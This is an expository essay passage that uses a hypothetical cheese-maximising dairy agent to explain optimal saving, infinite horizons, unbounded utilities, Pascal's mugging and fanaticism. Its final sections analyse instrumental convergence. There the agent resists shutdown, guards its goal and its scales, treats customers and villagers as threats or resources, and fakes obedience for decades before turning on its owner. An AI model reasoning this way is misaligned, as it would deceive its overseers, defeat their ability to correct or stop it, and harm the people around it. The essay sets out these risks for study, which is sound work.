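Constant growth at 10 per cent is the least realistic assumption over long periods. If the dairy could sustain it, after about 500 years it would be able to make the Earth's mass in cheese every year. A limit on inputs would stop growth much sooner. Suppose the region has only enough milk for 1,000 tonnes of cheese a year. The agent reaches that capacity in year 69. Another factory would then add nothing, so it makes cheese for the remaining 31 years and ends with about 30,900 tonnes. Unless it can get more milk elsewhere, it has no reason to wait until year 90 to start making cheese.

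Usually returns fall gradually rather than all at once. Shell (1968), in *Applications of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle to Economics*, studied a planner who divides output between consumption and investment when each extra unit of capital adds less than the one before. As in the dairy, the planner invests everything while the price of capital is above the value of consumption, and consumes everything while it is below. Here, though, the two can stay equal for a long time between the building phase and the final phase. During this plateau, the planner invests just enough to keep capital constant.

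To see this in the dairy, suppose that K factories produce √K tonnes of output a year, that a tonne of output builds one factory, and that 5 per cent of the factories wear out each year. The dairy starts with one factory. An extra factory adds 1/(2√K) tonnes a year, which falls to 5 per cent at 100 factories. Beyond that point, a new factory would add less output than its own upkeep requires. For a 100-year horizon, the best plan is then:

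- **Years 0 to 26:** the agent spends all output on building, until it has 100 factories.
- **Years 26 to 72:** it spends half of its ten tonnes a year on replacements and makes the other half into cheese.
- **Years 72 to 100:** it stops replacing factories and makes only cheese, while the number of factories falls to 25.

The total is about 433 tonnes. The first cheese now comes after 26 years, and a longer horizon would not delay it. Over a thousand years, the building and running-down phases would take as long as before, leaving a plateau of about 947 years. Shell proves the general result that the fraction of time spent away from the plateau approaches zero as the planning period grows. Economists call this a turnpike property, because the best route joins the plateau quickly and leaves it only near the end.

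The running-down phase follows from the fixed horizon. A factory's survival past year 100 adds nothing to the score, so the agent would let it decay even if the owner's grandchildren still needed cheese. Shell's planner has to leave a minimum amount of capital at the end, because "there is the post-planning period to worry about". The dairy owner would have to add a similar requirement herself.

In the actual game of Cookie Clicker, returns diminish because each purchase makes the next copy of the item 15 per cent more expensive. Suppose a player who starts at one cookie a second wants a million cookies, and can buy an item that initially costs 100 cookies and adds one cookie a second. Under Demaine and colleagues' stopping rule, the player should buy 9,999 copies if the price is fixed. Buying then takes up about 91 per cent of an 18-minute game. If the price rises by 15 per cent each time,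 the player should stop at 40 copies, and buying takes up only about 20 per cent of a game lasting more than eight hours. The long wait for cheese in the basic model therefore results largely from its constant growth.

The model also has only one kind of factory, which makes the best plan easy to find. Demaine and colleagues prove that a version of the game with several items and purchases only at fixed time steps is strongly NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But they also find that a simple greedy method comes close to the optimum in the ordinary game with rising prices and large targets, so an agent may not need the exact solution.

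### The risk of interruption

The plan that switches at year 90 produces nothing if someone stops the agent in year 89. Suppose there is a constant 5 per cent yearly rate at which the owner might shut it down, and that any cheese already made still counts. The chance of reaching time t is then e^(−0.05t), so cheese made later counts for less in the expected total. Mathematically this is the same as a 5 per cent discount rate. For a rate r below g, the agent should switch when the time remaining is

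τ = −ln(1 − r/g)/r

which here is about 13.9 years, so the switch comes at about year 86. When r reaches 10 per cent, investment no longer pays at any date, and the agent makes cheese from the first day.

With the 5 per cent risk, the best plan has an expected gross production of about 742 tonnes, but only a 1.3 per cent chance of producing any cheese. In the other cases the owner stops the agent while it is still building. An agent that makes cheese from the first day produces some in every case, with an expected total of about 20 tonnes. An agent whose utility is linear in tonnes still prefers the long wait, because the few successes are large enough to outweigh the failures. One whose utility is the square root of total tonnes would make at least some cheese early, because the first small amount adds so much utility.

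If the linear agent could be certain that nobody would interrupt it, its expected total would rise from 742 tonnes of cheese to about 81,000, which gives it a strong reason to care about who can switch it off.

### When extra cheese is worth less

The switch is also sudden because value is linear in the cheese made each year. The plan would change if each extra unit of cheese within a year were worth less than the last. But if the agent's utility were the square root of its total over the century, and nothing were uncertain, it would still switch at year 90, because the plan with the most cheese would still have the highest utility.

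For example, let each moment count as the logarithm of the rate at which the dairy makes cheese. Doubling the rate from 1 tonne a year to 2 then adds as much as doubling it from 1,000 to 2,000. Under the maximum principle, the best share of output to make into cheese at time t is

1 − u = 1/(g(T − t))

until the share reaches 1. The agent makes 10 per cent of its output into cheese on the first day, 20 per cent at year 50 and 50 per cent at year 80. From year 90 onwards it makes everything into cheese, so investment ends on the same date as before. Its gross production is about 16,200 tonnes, a fifth of the maximum, but no year is without cheese. Shell finds the same kind of change in his model: when the value of extra consumption falls, the share saved varies continuously instead of jumping between fixed levels.

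This agent is much closer to what the owner wants, and we can learn more from its early behaviour. But it still reinvests 90 per cent of its output at first, because the future is long and growth is fast, so customers get only a tenth of a tonne of cheese in the first year.

### Ramsey's saving problem

This line of work began with *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (Ramsey, 1928), which asked how much of its income a nation should save. Economists made little use of the paper until the 1960s, when optimal control gave them a convenient way to handle such problems.

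Ramsey adds up enjoyment over time, as the dairy's agent adds up cheese, and in his main analysis he gives later enjoyment the same weight as earlier enjoyment. To discount it, he writes, is "ethically indefensible". But he assumes that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he calls Bliss. His nation lasts for ever, and it tries to make the total shortfall from Bliss as small as possible. The rule he derives is

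rate of saving × marginal utility of money = Bliss − present rate of enjoyment

where the marginal utility of money is the enjoyment that one more pound of spending would bring.

John Maynard Keynes showed Frank Ramsey a short way to derive the saving rule. Suppose the nation saves z pounds a year. If it saves one pound less this year, its whole path towards Bliss is delayed by 1/z of a year. It therefore has 1/z of a year less at Bliss and 1/z of a year more at its present level of enjoyment. At the best rate of saving, the net loss equals the enjoyment from spending the extra pound, which gives the rule.

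Ramsey illustrates the rule with a family that has an income of £500 a year. On his made-up scale of enjoyment, Bliss is 8 and spending £200 a year gives 3, a shortfall of 5. An extra pound of spending at that level adds about one-sixtieth of a unit, so the family should save £300, because 300 sixtieths make 5. He admits that this is far more than anyone would normally suggest. The dairy's agent saves everything for 90 years because its objective has no ceiling and every tonne counts equally.

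A closer parallel to the dairy's fixed horizon is Ramsey's case of a person who lives for a limited time and wants to leave a certain sum to heirs. If the sum is larger than the person's present wealth and life is short, the best plan is to save throughout. With a long life, it is better to save first and draw down the savings later. In Ramsey's analysis, people who discount future enjoyment at a rate above the rate of interest run down their capital, borrow what they can and sink towards bare subsistence. The dairy's agent cannot consume its factories, so when the discount rate is above g it never builds any.

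Ramsey thought his most serious omission was the possibility that wars and earthquakes would destroy what people had saved. A low rate of interest couldn't represent this adequately, because such disasters destroy the capital as well as the interest. He also had to assume that the community's motives would stay the same, so that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings. The dairy's plan depends on a similar assumption, that its owners would leave a growing set of factories alone for 90 years while receiving no cheese.

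## Endless time, unlimited totals and the missing best plan

The dairy's agent stops building factories at year 90 only because the owner stops counting cheese at year 100. If she counts over all of time, a new factory always has time to make back what it took to build, so the rule that gave year 90 no longer gives any date. Unlimited totals cause a separate problem, which can arise even in a single afternoon. An agent that values every extra tonne equally can face a gamble so large that its usual way of choosing no longer works. An endless, growing dairy has both problems, but each can occur without the other.

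### Waiting for ever

Suppose capacity still grows at 10 per cent a year when the agent reinvests everything, and the owner discounts later cheese at 5 per cent a year. An agent that builds until year s and then makes only cheese has a capacity of e^(0.1s) tonnes a year from then on. Its discounted total is

∫ₛ^∞ e^(−0.05t) · e^(0.1s) dt = 20·e^(0.05s)

Starting at once yields 20 tonnes of cheese, starting at year 50 about 244, and starting at year 100 about 2,970. A later start always yields more, so there is no best starting date, yet an agent that never starts makes no cheese.

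An agent that decides year by year ends up with the worst plan available, which is never to start. Each year it compares starting now with starting next year, finds that waiting adds about 5 per cent to the total, and waits.

There is no best plan when capacity grows faster than the discount shrinks its value. At a discount rate of exactly 10 per cent, every starting date is worth 10 tonnes, so the agent can pick any of them. At a higher rate, it should start at once.

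The agent could also reinvest half its output for ever. Its cheese output would then start at half a tonne a year and grow at 5 per cent, which exactly cancels the discount. Each year would add half a tonne after discounting, so the total would be infinite. Reinvesting 60 or 70 per cent for ever also gives an infinite total, so the score gives no way to choose between these plans.

### Wine that keeps improving

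There may be no best plan even when nothing of unlimited value is at stake. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John L. Pollock published in the journal *Noûs* in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. When should its owner drink it?

Suppose a bottle opened after n years is worth 100·n/(n + 1) points. It is worth 50 points after one year, about 91 after ten and 99 after ninety-nine, and its value approaches 100 without ever reaching it. Waiting another year always adds a little, and never opening the bottle scores nothing, so no plan is best even though the scores are bounded.

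The ceiling still matters in practice because it gives "good enough" a clear meaning. Somebody who opens the bottle after 99 years gives up less than one point compared with any other plan. But in the endless dairy, whatever date the agent picks, some later date is worth a thousand times more.

A computer running a program of fixed length, with no outside input, can't choose among all possible dates. Only finitely many such programs exist, and of those that eventually open the bottle, the best is the one that waits longest. Its waiting time is a version of a busy beaver number, and as the permitted length increases, these numbers grow faster than any function a computer can calculate. No general method can find this program, so knowing that it exists gives the designer little help.

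### Comparing totals that never end

Economists who study growth without an end date often compare plans using the overtaking criterion. Plan A overtakes plan B if, from some date onwards, A's running total is always higher than B's. A dairy that makes two tonnes of cheese a year for ever therefore beats one that makes one tonne a year, even though both totals are infinite.

Some pairs of plans can't be ranked by their running totals. Suppose one dairy makes 1 tonne in year 1 and 2 tonnes in every later odd year, while another makes 2 tonnes in every even year. The first is a tonne ahead after each odd year and a tonne behind after each even year, so neither stays ahead permanently.

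Even when the criterion ranks every pair of plans, there may be no best plan. With the 5 per cent discount, reinvesting 60 per cent of output for ever overtakes reinvesting half at about year 43. Reinvesting 70 per cent overtakes 60 per cent at about year 51. Any fixed share below 100 per cent eventually loses to a larger one, but reinvesting 100 per cent yields no cheese.

The regional limit on milk changes this by capping output at 1,000 tonnes of cheese a year, which the dairy can reach in year 69. Suppose also that the owner doesn't discount. If the agent makes one tonne of cheese before then, when capacity is k tonnes a year, it delays the schedule by 1/k of a year and loses 1,000/k tonnes. Since k is still below 1,000, the loss is larger than the gain. Building until year 69 and making 1,000 tonnes a year from then on overtakes every plan that starts making cheese earlier or builds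 for longer. The argument is much like the one Keynes gave Ramsey. The total over endless time is infinite, but a best plan exists because annual output has a ceiling that the agent can reach.

Another approach ranks plans by their long-run average output, which is the value that total output up to time T, divided by T, approaches as T increases. The milk-limited dairy scores 1,000 tonnes a year. An agent that does nothing for a million years first gets the same score, because the effect of any finite delay on the average shrinks to zero as T increases.

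Sometimes the average doesn't approach any value. Suppose a dairy makes a tonne a year for one year, nothing for two, a tonne a year for four, nothing for eight, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last. Its average yearly output keeps swinging between about one-third and two-thirds of a tonne.

### When the dairy might burn down

Even if the owner never closes the count, a fire may destroy the dairy. Like the risk of a shutdown, a constant 5 per cent yearly risk of fire acts as a 5 per cent discount rate. The formula 20·e^(0.05s) therefore also gives the expected total for an agent that doesn't discount but faces this risk. That total is the chance of surviving to year s, multiplied by the capacity at that date and by the expected 20 further years of production. For year 100, the chance of survival is about 0.7 per cent and the capacity is about 22,000 tonnes a year.

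If the agent waits until year 200, its chance of making any cheese falls to about 1 in 22,000, but its expected total rises to about 440,000 tonnes. Waiting longer raises the expected total without limit, while the chance of making any cheese approaches zero.

The risk of fire adds to the discount rate. If the owner also discounts at 5 per cent, the combined rate is 10 per cent, and all starting dates are equally good again. A somewhat higher risk of fire would make the agent start at once, provided it was sure of that risk.

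Suppose it is 99 per cent sure that the yearly risk is 15 per cent, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is only 5 per cent. Without discounting, the expected total from starting in year s is

6.6·e^(−0.05s) + 0.2·e^(0.05s)

Starting at once gives 6.8 tonnes. The total falls to about 2.3 at year 35, then rises, passing 6.8 at about year 70 and reaching about 30 at year 100. The second term, which comes entirely from the possibility that the agent thinks unlikely, determines the ranking of distant dates, and there is again no best date.

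### Double or nothing

The agent can also make the same trade of probability for size quickly. Suppose it is offered a series of bets, each with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the stake and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. The agent starts with one tonne of cheese and stakes everything each time. Each round multiplies its expected cheese by 1.02, so after 100 rounds it expects about 7.2 tonnes. The chance that it has any cheese left is 0.51¹⁰⁰, or about 6 in 10³⁰. If it does, it has 2¹⁰⁰ tonnes, about 200 million times the mass of the Earth.

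With exactly 100 rounds, the best plan for an agent whose utility is linear in tonnes is to bet everything every time. If it can play for as long as it likes, there is no best plan, as with the wine. Stopping after n rounds has an expected value of 1.02ⁿ tonnes, so one more round always raises it, but an agent that never stops is certain to lose everything.

*Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a gambler called Bob who has a 60 per cent chance of winning each round. If he stakes all his money every time, he has about a 0.6 per cent chance of having any left after ten rounds. The post treats this as a reason to reject expected value as a guide to such games. A commenter replies that if Bob wants the highest expected final sum, he should bet it all. Both points are correct, since the commenter addresses whether the bet suits that goal and the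 post addresses whether anyone should have it.

Kelly betting means staking the share of wealth that maximises its expected logarithm. With a 51 per cent chance of winning, that share is 2 per cent each round, and the typical result after 100 rounds is about 1.02 tonnes. An agent with logarithmic utility would accept that small gain, but its utility has no ceiling, so a large enough prize can tempt it too.

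### The St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging

In the St Petersburg game, the agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, it receives 2ⁿ tonnes. It has a 1/2 chance of 2 tonnes, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds one tonne to the expected total:

½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, although every possible prize is finite and half of all games pay only 2 tonnes. The chance of winning at least 1,024 tonnes is 1 in 512. A linear maximiser would still give up any finite amount of cheese to play one game.

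Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that after playing once, the agent would swap its prize for a fresh game, however much cheese it had won. Since this holds for every result, it seems that the fresh game must be better than the first one, but the two games are identical. Making the agent risk-averse doesn't solve the problem if its utility remains unbounded. For example, if utility is the square root of tonnes, prizes of 4ⁿ tonnes produce the same infinite sum. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to the mathematician Karl Menger in 1934.

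Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument for betting on God, requires only a promise, whereas a St Petersburg game requires an honest casino with unlimited cheese. A stranger asks the agent for one tonne of cheese and promises to bring back 10³⁰ tonnes tomorrow. If the agent thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that he is telling the truth, the promise has an expected value of 10¹⁰ tonnes, so an agent that maximises expected cheese hands over the tonne. If the agent thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more.

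The agent is safe only if its belief in the promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. If each doubling of the promise halves its credibility, the stranger gains nothing by promising more. Some writers call this reduction a leverage penalty. Simplicity alone hardly justifies it, because a few extra symbols can turn 10³⁰ into a number with 10³⁰ digits. An agent that thinks simple hypotheses are more likely may therefore consider the larger promise almost as likely as the smaller one.

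### When expected totals don't exist

This problem also arises when nobody makes a promise. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that doesn't know how its environment works. The environment is a function that turns each input, a whole number, into an output, and the agent values the outputs. His theorem has three main premises:

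- The agent gives some probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far.
- Those probabilities don't shrink too fast. A computer can calculate a positive lower bound for each from the number of its program in a list.
- The size of the agent's utility is always at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these premises, the expected utility of any input the agent hasn't yet tried is a sum that doesn't converge. The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver numbers: the largest output that any of the first n programs gives for that input. As n increases, this number repeatedly exceeds any function that a computer can calculate. De Blanc uses each of these programs to build a hypothesis that matches all the agent's evidence, then yields a utility whose absolute value is at least as large as the program's output. The hypothesis's probability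 can shrink only at a rate that a computer can bound, and the utility repeatedly grows enough to outweigh that shrinkage. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge.

More evidence doesn't help, because any finite set of observations still fits some hypotheses of this kind. So, under the premises about probability, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

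*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act repeatedly. It shows that if a utility function has no computable ceiling, in a sense the paper makes precise, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function has no such floor either, the expected utility is always undefined. An agent then cannot use expected utility to compare policies.

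De Blanc considers the weakest premise to be that utility depends only on what the agent perceives. He compares this to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. The premise would fit an agent that valued the reading on a cheese scale, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to one that values the cheese itself. Whether the expected total exists for that agent depends on the details of its utility function. He also suggests considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no computer can calculate, but thinks bounding utility may be the simplest approach.

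### A contradiction without a utility function

Perhaps the fault lies in expected utility, and a different rule could handle unlimited cheese. Paul Christiano's *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* gives a reason for doubt. Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, assumes only that the agent prefers some gambles to others. It may be unable to compare some pairs, and its preferences need not even be transitive. He then shows that three conditions can't all hold:

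- **Antisymmetry:** the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last.
- **Dominance:** if a gamble has several possible stages or prizes, even infinitely many, replacing each with something better makes the whole gamble better.

Suppose an agent wants cheese, and the possible outcomes are 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 tonnes and so on. The agent prefers a half chance of 3 tonnes to 1 tonne for certain, a half chance of 9 to 3 for certain, and so on. Suppose it then faces a gamble with a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of 1 tonne, a 1/8 chance of 3 tonnes, a 1/16 chance of 9, and so on.

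Suppose the agent replaces each outcome, including nothing, with a half chance of the next prize up and a half chance of nothing. By dominance, the new gamble must be better. But the chance of 1 tonne is now half of 1/2, which is 1/4 as before. The chance of 3 tonnes is half of 1/4, which is 1/8 as before, and the same holds for every larger prize. The remaining chance of nothing is still 1/2. The new gamble is therefore identical to the original, so the agent would have to prefer the gamble to itself.

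Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utilities, but notes that they describe what somebody wants, so we may not be free to reject them. An agent that values every tonne of cheese equally has unbounded utilities by design. One commenter instead blames the range of gambles considered. If extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, expected utilities remain finite, and an agent can mix any finite number of such gambles without trouble. Christiano accepts that somebody could decline to rank every gamble, but replies that his own beliefs about what the world might be like already seem to give divergent expectations, as in the St Petersburg paradox, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people.

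### Timid or reckless

Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar difficulty using only gambles with two outcomes. On your deathbed, you receive a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 exchanges, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

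They conclude that any theory for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome properties. Under a reckless theory, any sure thing, however good, is worse than any chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. Under a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight drop in its probability. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless exactly when value has no upper limit. The linear cheese maximiser is therefore reckless, and would accept all 50,000 exchanges if the prize were cheese.

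Timid theories are not obviously better. Suppose that value has a ceiling, and that 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to it. One option gives you those years if a coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. The other gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but an hour and one second of misery on tails. Since the extra years add almost nothing, a timid theory can favour the first option because its misery is one second shorter.

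A ceiling can also make choices depend on remote events. If the universe already contains a great deal of value, perhaps in galaxies we will never reach, little room remains below the ceiling, so helping people here counts for less. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could be trivial for that reason.

The problems with recklessness are familiar from the St Petersburg game, but they don't depend on expected utility theory. Given any prize, a reckless agent prefers a half chance of some second prize to the first for certain. It also prefers a quarter chance of some third prize to the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers this series of better prizes with those chances seems better than every prize it could yield. With weak further assumptions, a reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite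 prize to any finite prize for certain.

### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion, often called fanaticism. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that it is highly plausible once we see what rejecting it involves. The paper's main example is a choice between two donations of $2,000. One will certainly prevent a death from malaria. The other pays for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that could be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives.

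Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson admits that this goes against his own intuition, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

He also argues that rejecting fanaticism has four unwelcome consequences. Opponents must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. They must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide the ranking. They must let rankings depend on events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. And they must often reject a ranking that they already know they would accept if they learned more.

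This defence suggests that a preference for long shots is weak evidence that the agent is reasoning badly, since a careful philosopher can defend the same attitude to risk when the prize is human lives. The defence does not support cheese as a goal. The attitude also applies to losses. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines the view so that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

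A middle position is possible. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) argues that nobody can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality. But it favours letting people who dislike fanaticism have incomplete preferences, so that they needn't rank every long shot against every sure thing, rather than recommending that they become fanatics. An agent built this way would need a further rule for what to do when it has no preference.

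### Does physics make the problem go away?

The most common reply is that the real world has no infinities. The agent can reach only a finite amount of matter, and usable energy will eventually run out. If it has finitely many possible plans and each has a finite expected score, one of them must score at least as high as all the others. One commenter on Christiano's post suggests deriving a finite number of possible outcomes from the greatest amount of information that a region can hold, multiplied by the volume of space and time that the agent can affect before the universe runs down.

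A limit on the total doesn't guarantee a best plan, because EverBetter Wine has bounded value and still has no best opening date. The agent also needs a last date at which it can act, or a penalty for waiting that eventually exceeds the gain. Physical limits could set the last date.

A known limit also makes the expected prize in the St Petersburg game finite. If the prize is capped at 10⁵⁰ tonnes, roughly the mass of the ordinary matter in the observable universe, the expected prize falls from infinity to about 167 tonnes. Each doubling of the limit adds only one tonne. An agent certain of the limit would refuse to give up 200 tonnes to play.

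A limit keeps the agent's expected prize finite only if the agent is certain of the limit. If it gives even a one-in-a-billion chance to a version of the game with no limit, its expected prize is infinite again. A small chance of a very large finite total can also determine its choice. Suppose one plan yields 10⁴⁰ tonnes under known physics, and another yields 10⁷⁰ tonnes if known physics is badly wrong and nothing otherwise. A linear maximiser that thinks there is a 1 in 10²⁰ chance that known physics is badly wrong expects 10⁵⁰ tonnes from the second plan, and chooses it. Wilkinson makes the same point about the positronium proposal, which probably fails in our universe, though we can't rule it out.

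The designer could make the agent give zero probability to totals above the limit. It would then ignore the long shots, but no evidence could change its mind, because a probability of zero stays zero under the usual updating rules. A gentler method is to make probability fall faster than the total grows. If the agent gives a chance of 10^(−2k) to a total of 10^k tonnes, for each whole number k, the expected total is finite. If it gives a chance of 10^(−k), each size adds one tonne to the expected total, which diverges. Physics alone doesn't determine which of these probabilities the agent should give to physics being wrong.

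The vast possibilities may not change what an agent does at first. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that for humanity, whatever best helps our descendants survive and flourish may also give the best chance of an infinite payoff, if one is possible. An agent that wants cheese would have similar reasons to keep running, gather resources and learn more physics, whether or not the limit was real.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They can build a superb but finite utopia, or keep looking for a way to create infinite value. If any chance of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite good, they are likely to spend nearly everything on the search and continue until they are completely certain it will fail. A cheese maximiser at the same stage, with the same doubt, could use its factories for research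 indefinitely and make hardly any cheese.

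## What the agent does to the rest of the world

Suppose the dairy's agent plans far better than its owner, its score is cheese-years over the next ten billion years with no discounting, and frozen cheese keeps for as long as the freezers run. People, rivers and rival dairies then matter to the agent only through their effect on the stock of cheese. The agent isn't hostile to the valley around it, but whether it drains the river depends on how much the water would add to that stock. Four other aims follow from this goal and a few facts about the world.

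### From cheese to control

The agent has a reason to stay running. Suppose the dairy holds 1,000 tonnes. If the owner switches the agent off, customers will eat the stock within a year, which leaves at most 1,000 more tonne-years. If the agent keeps running, it can score 10¹³ tonne-years by keeping those 1,000 tonnes frozen. Cutting the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point therefore raises its expected score by about 10¹¹ tonne-years. This reason doesn't depend on a fear of death, and the agent would accept a shutdown if a better machine with the same goal were ready to take over.

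The agent also has a reason to keep its goal, since it would judge any new goal by how much cheese adopting it would produce. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more basic than survival for software that can copy itself, because a copy with the same goal does the same work. He also lists exceptions, where an agent might change its goal. Farmers who could inspect the agent's goals might refuse to sell milk to a machine that cared only about cheese. The agent might then adopt honest dealing as a goal in its own right, if the milk would add more cheese than honest dealing would lose.

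Matter and energy are useful to the agent because cheese is made of matter, and freezers, spare parts and guards need both. Bostrom argues that even modest goals can lead to large demands. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made exactly 32, unless it had a better use for them. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter for planning and defence. A sufficiently advanced agent would need few resources of its own to expand, because it would only have to build one probe that could make copies of itself.

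The agent's last aim is to remove threats to the stock, and what counts as a threat depends on how the cheese is counted. Eating a tonne today doesn't lower a gross production score, but it reduces this agent's total by up to 10¹⁰ tonne-years. The customers the owner wanted to feed are therefore a source of loss, along with mice and mould. Bostrom writes that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

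In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called such aims drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety. He adds that almost all such systems will protect the way they measure success from corruption, so the agent would guard the scales that weigh its cheese as well as the cheese itself.

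Bostrom's version, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological pull, and people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without feeling one.

### A model with regions and resources

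*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models part of this argument mathematically. It divides the world into finitely many regions, each with finitely many possible states. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions need resources, and some produce them. Regions can affect each other only through the resources the agent holds. The agent's utility is the sum of a separate value for each region's final state, and the agent always finds the best plan.

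Suppose one region is a village, and the agent gives every state of the village the same value. Suppose also that some plan for the village replaces the resources it uses and yields enough extra for the agent to get a better result elsewhere than it could without any resources from the village. By the main theorem, every optimal plan then includes at least one action in the village that produces new resources. If the extra resources would be of no use elsewhere, a weaker theorem applies, and at least one optimal plan includes such an action, though others may leave the village alone.

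The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the village. Here, Δu is the difference in value between the best and worst states of the village. If the village's resources can raise the value achieved elsewhere above u + Δu, every optimal plan still takes some of those resources. For example, if the state of the village changes the agent's score by at most 500 points and its fields could add 800 points of cheese elsewhere, the agent will use the fields.

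Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world in which each region is a string of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, permanently destroying it, to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a digit. It tries to maximise the number of 1s, weighted by region. If it gives a region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the digits in that region, or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it burns digits or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 remains. Anyone living there who wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would lose it either way.

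In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent's utility depends only on the final state of the world, so the model describes a goal scored at a single moment. It would also cover cheese-years if each region's state recorded both its present stock and the tonne-years it has earned so far. The theorems would then apply over any finite horizon. Self-preservation fits less well, because the model places the agent outside the world it acts on. The model can represent the agent's death only crudely, for instance with added states that leave the agent no useful actions.

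The theorems' conclusion is also weaker than the word "seize" suggests, because an agent can satisfy it by trading fairly. Buying milk from the villagers, for example, is an action that produces new resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret the result to mean that the agent will trade as long as it gains more from trade than from force, which may stop being true once it is much stronger than everyone else.

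They also argue that the abundance of energy in space doesn't mean a powerful machine would leave us alone, because the energy here would still be useful to it. The agent would leave the village alone only if taking the village's resources lost it more than it gained. They doubt this, since each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. By the same comparison, the agent drains the river if the water adds more tonne-years than the pumps, the lost trade and the villagers' resistance take away.

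### What a delay costs

Any agent with a long-term goal has some version of these aims. Summing over time also determines how the agent trades speed against safety. Suppose it will eventually hold a constant stock, so that its score builds up evenly over T = 10¹⁰ years. If it starts D years late and has a probability p of surviving to start, its expected score is proportional to p(T − D). Raising p from 0.99 to 1 is worth a delay of D years when

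T − D = 0.99T, so D = 0.01T = 10⁸ years

Adding one percentage point to the agent's chance of survival is therefore worth a hundred million years of delay. If the chance rises from 49 to 50 per cent instead, the point is worth twice as long a delay, because it is a larger share of the agent's chance of survival. With a horizon of 100 years, the first calculation gives a delay of only one year.

Utilitarians who want as many worthwhile lives as possible can make the same calculation for humanity. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1 per cent of a billion is ten million, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by over ten million years. The agent's figure is ten times larger because its horizon is ten times longer. Somebody who cares only about people already alive would put more weight on speed, since those people could die during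 the delay.

A patient agent loses little by behaving well for a long time. Thirty years of obedience reduces its total by three parts in a billion. If waiting those thirty years makes turning against its owner even one in a hundred million less likely to fail, it should wait. Bostrom warns against relying on cooperation of this kind, because it would end as soon as the agent expected to score more without it. The owner would learn very little from thirty years of good service about what the agent would do once she could no longer stop it.

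The agent must also consider the risks of waiting. Suppose it has a constant 1 per cent yearly risk of destruction, so it expects to operate for about 100 more years. By making no cheese for 50 years, it could build defences that halve the risk from then on. It has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving those 50 years, after which it would expect to operate for another 200. It therefore builds the defences, because they raise its expected productive years from 100 to about 121. To have a good chance of lasting ten billion years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to around one in ten billion, including the risk that people switch it off.

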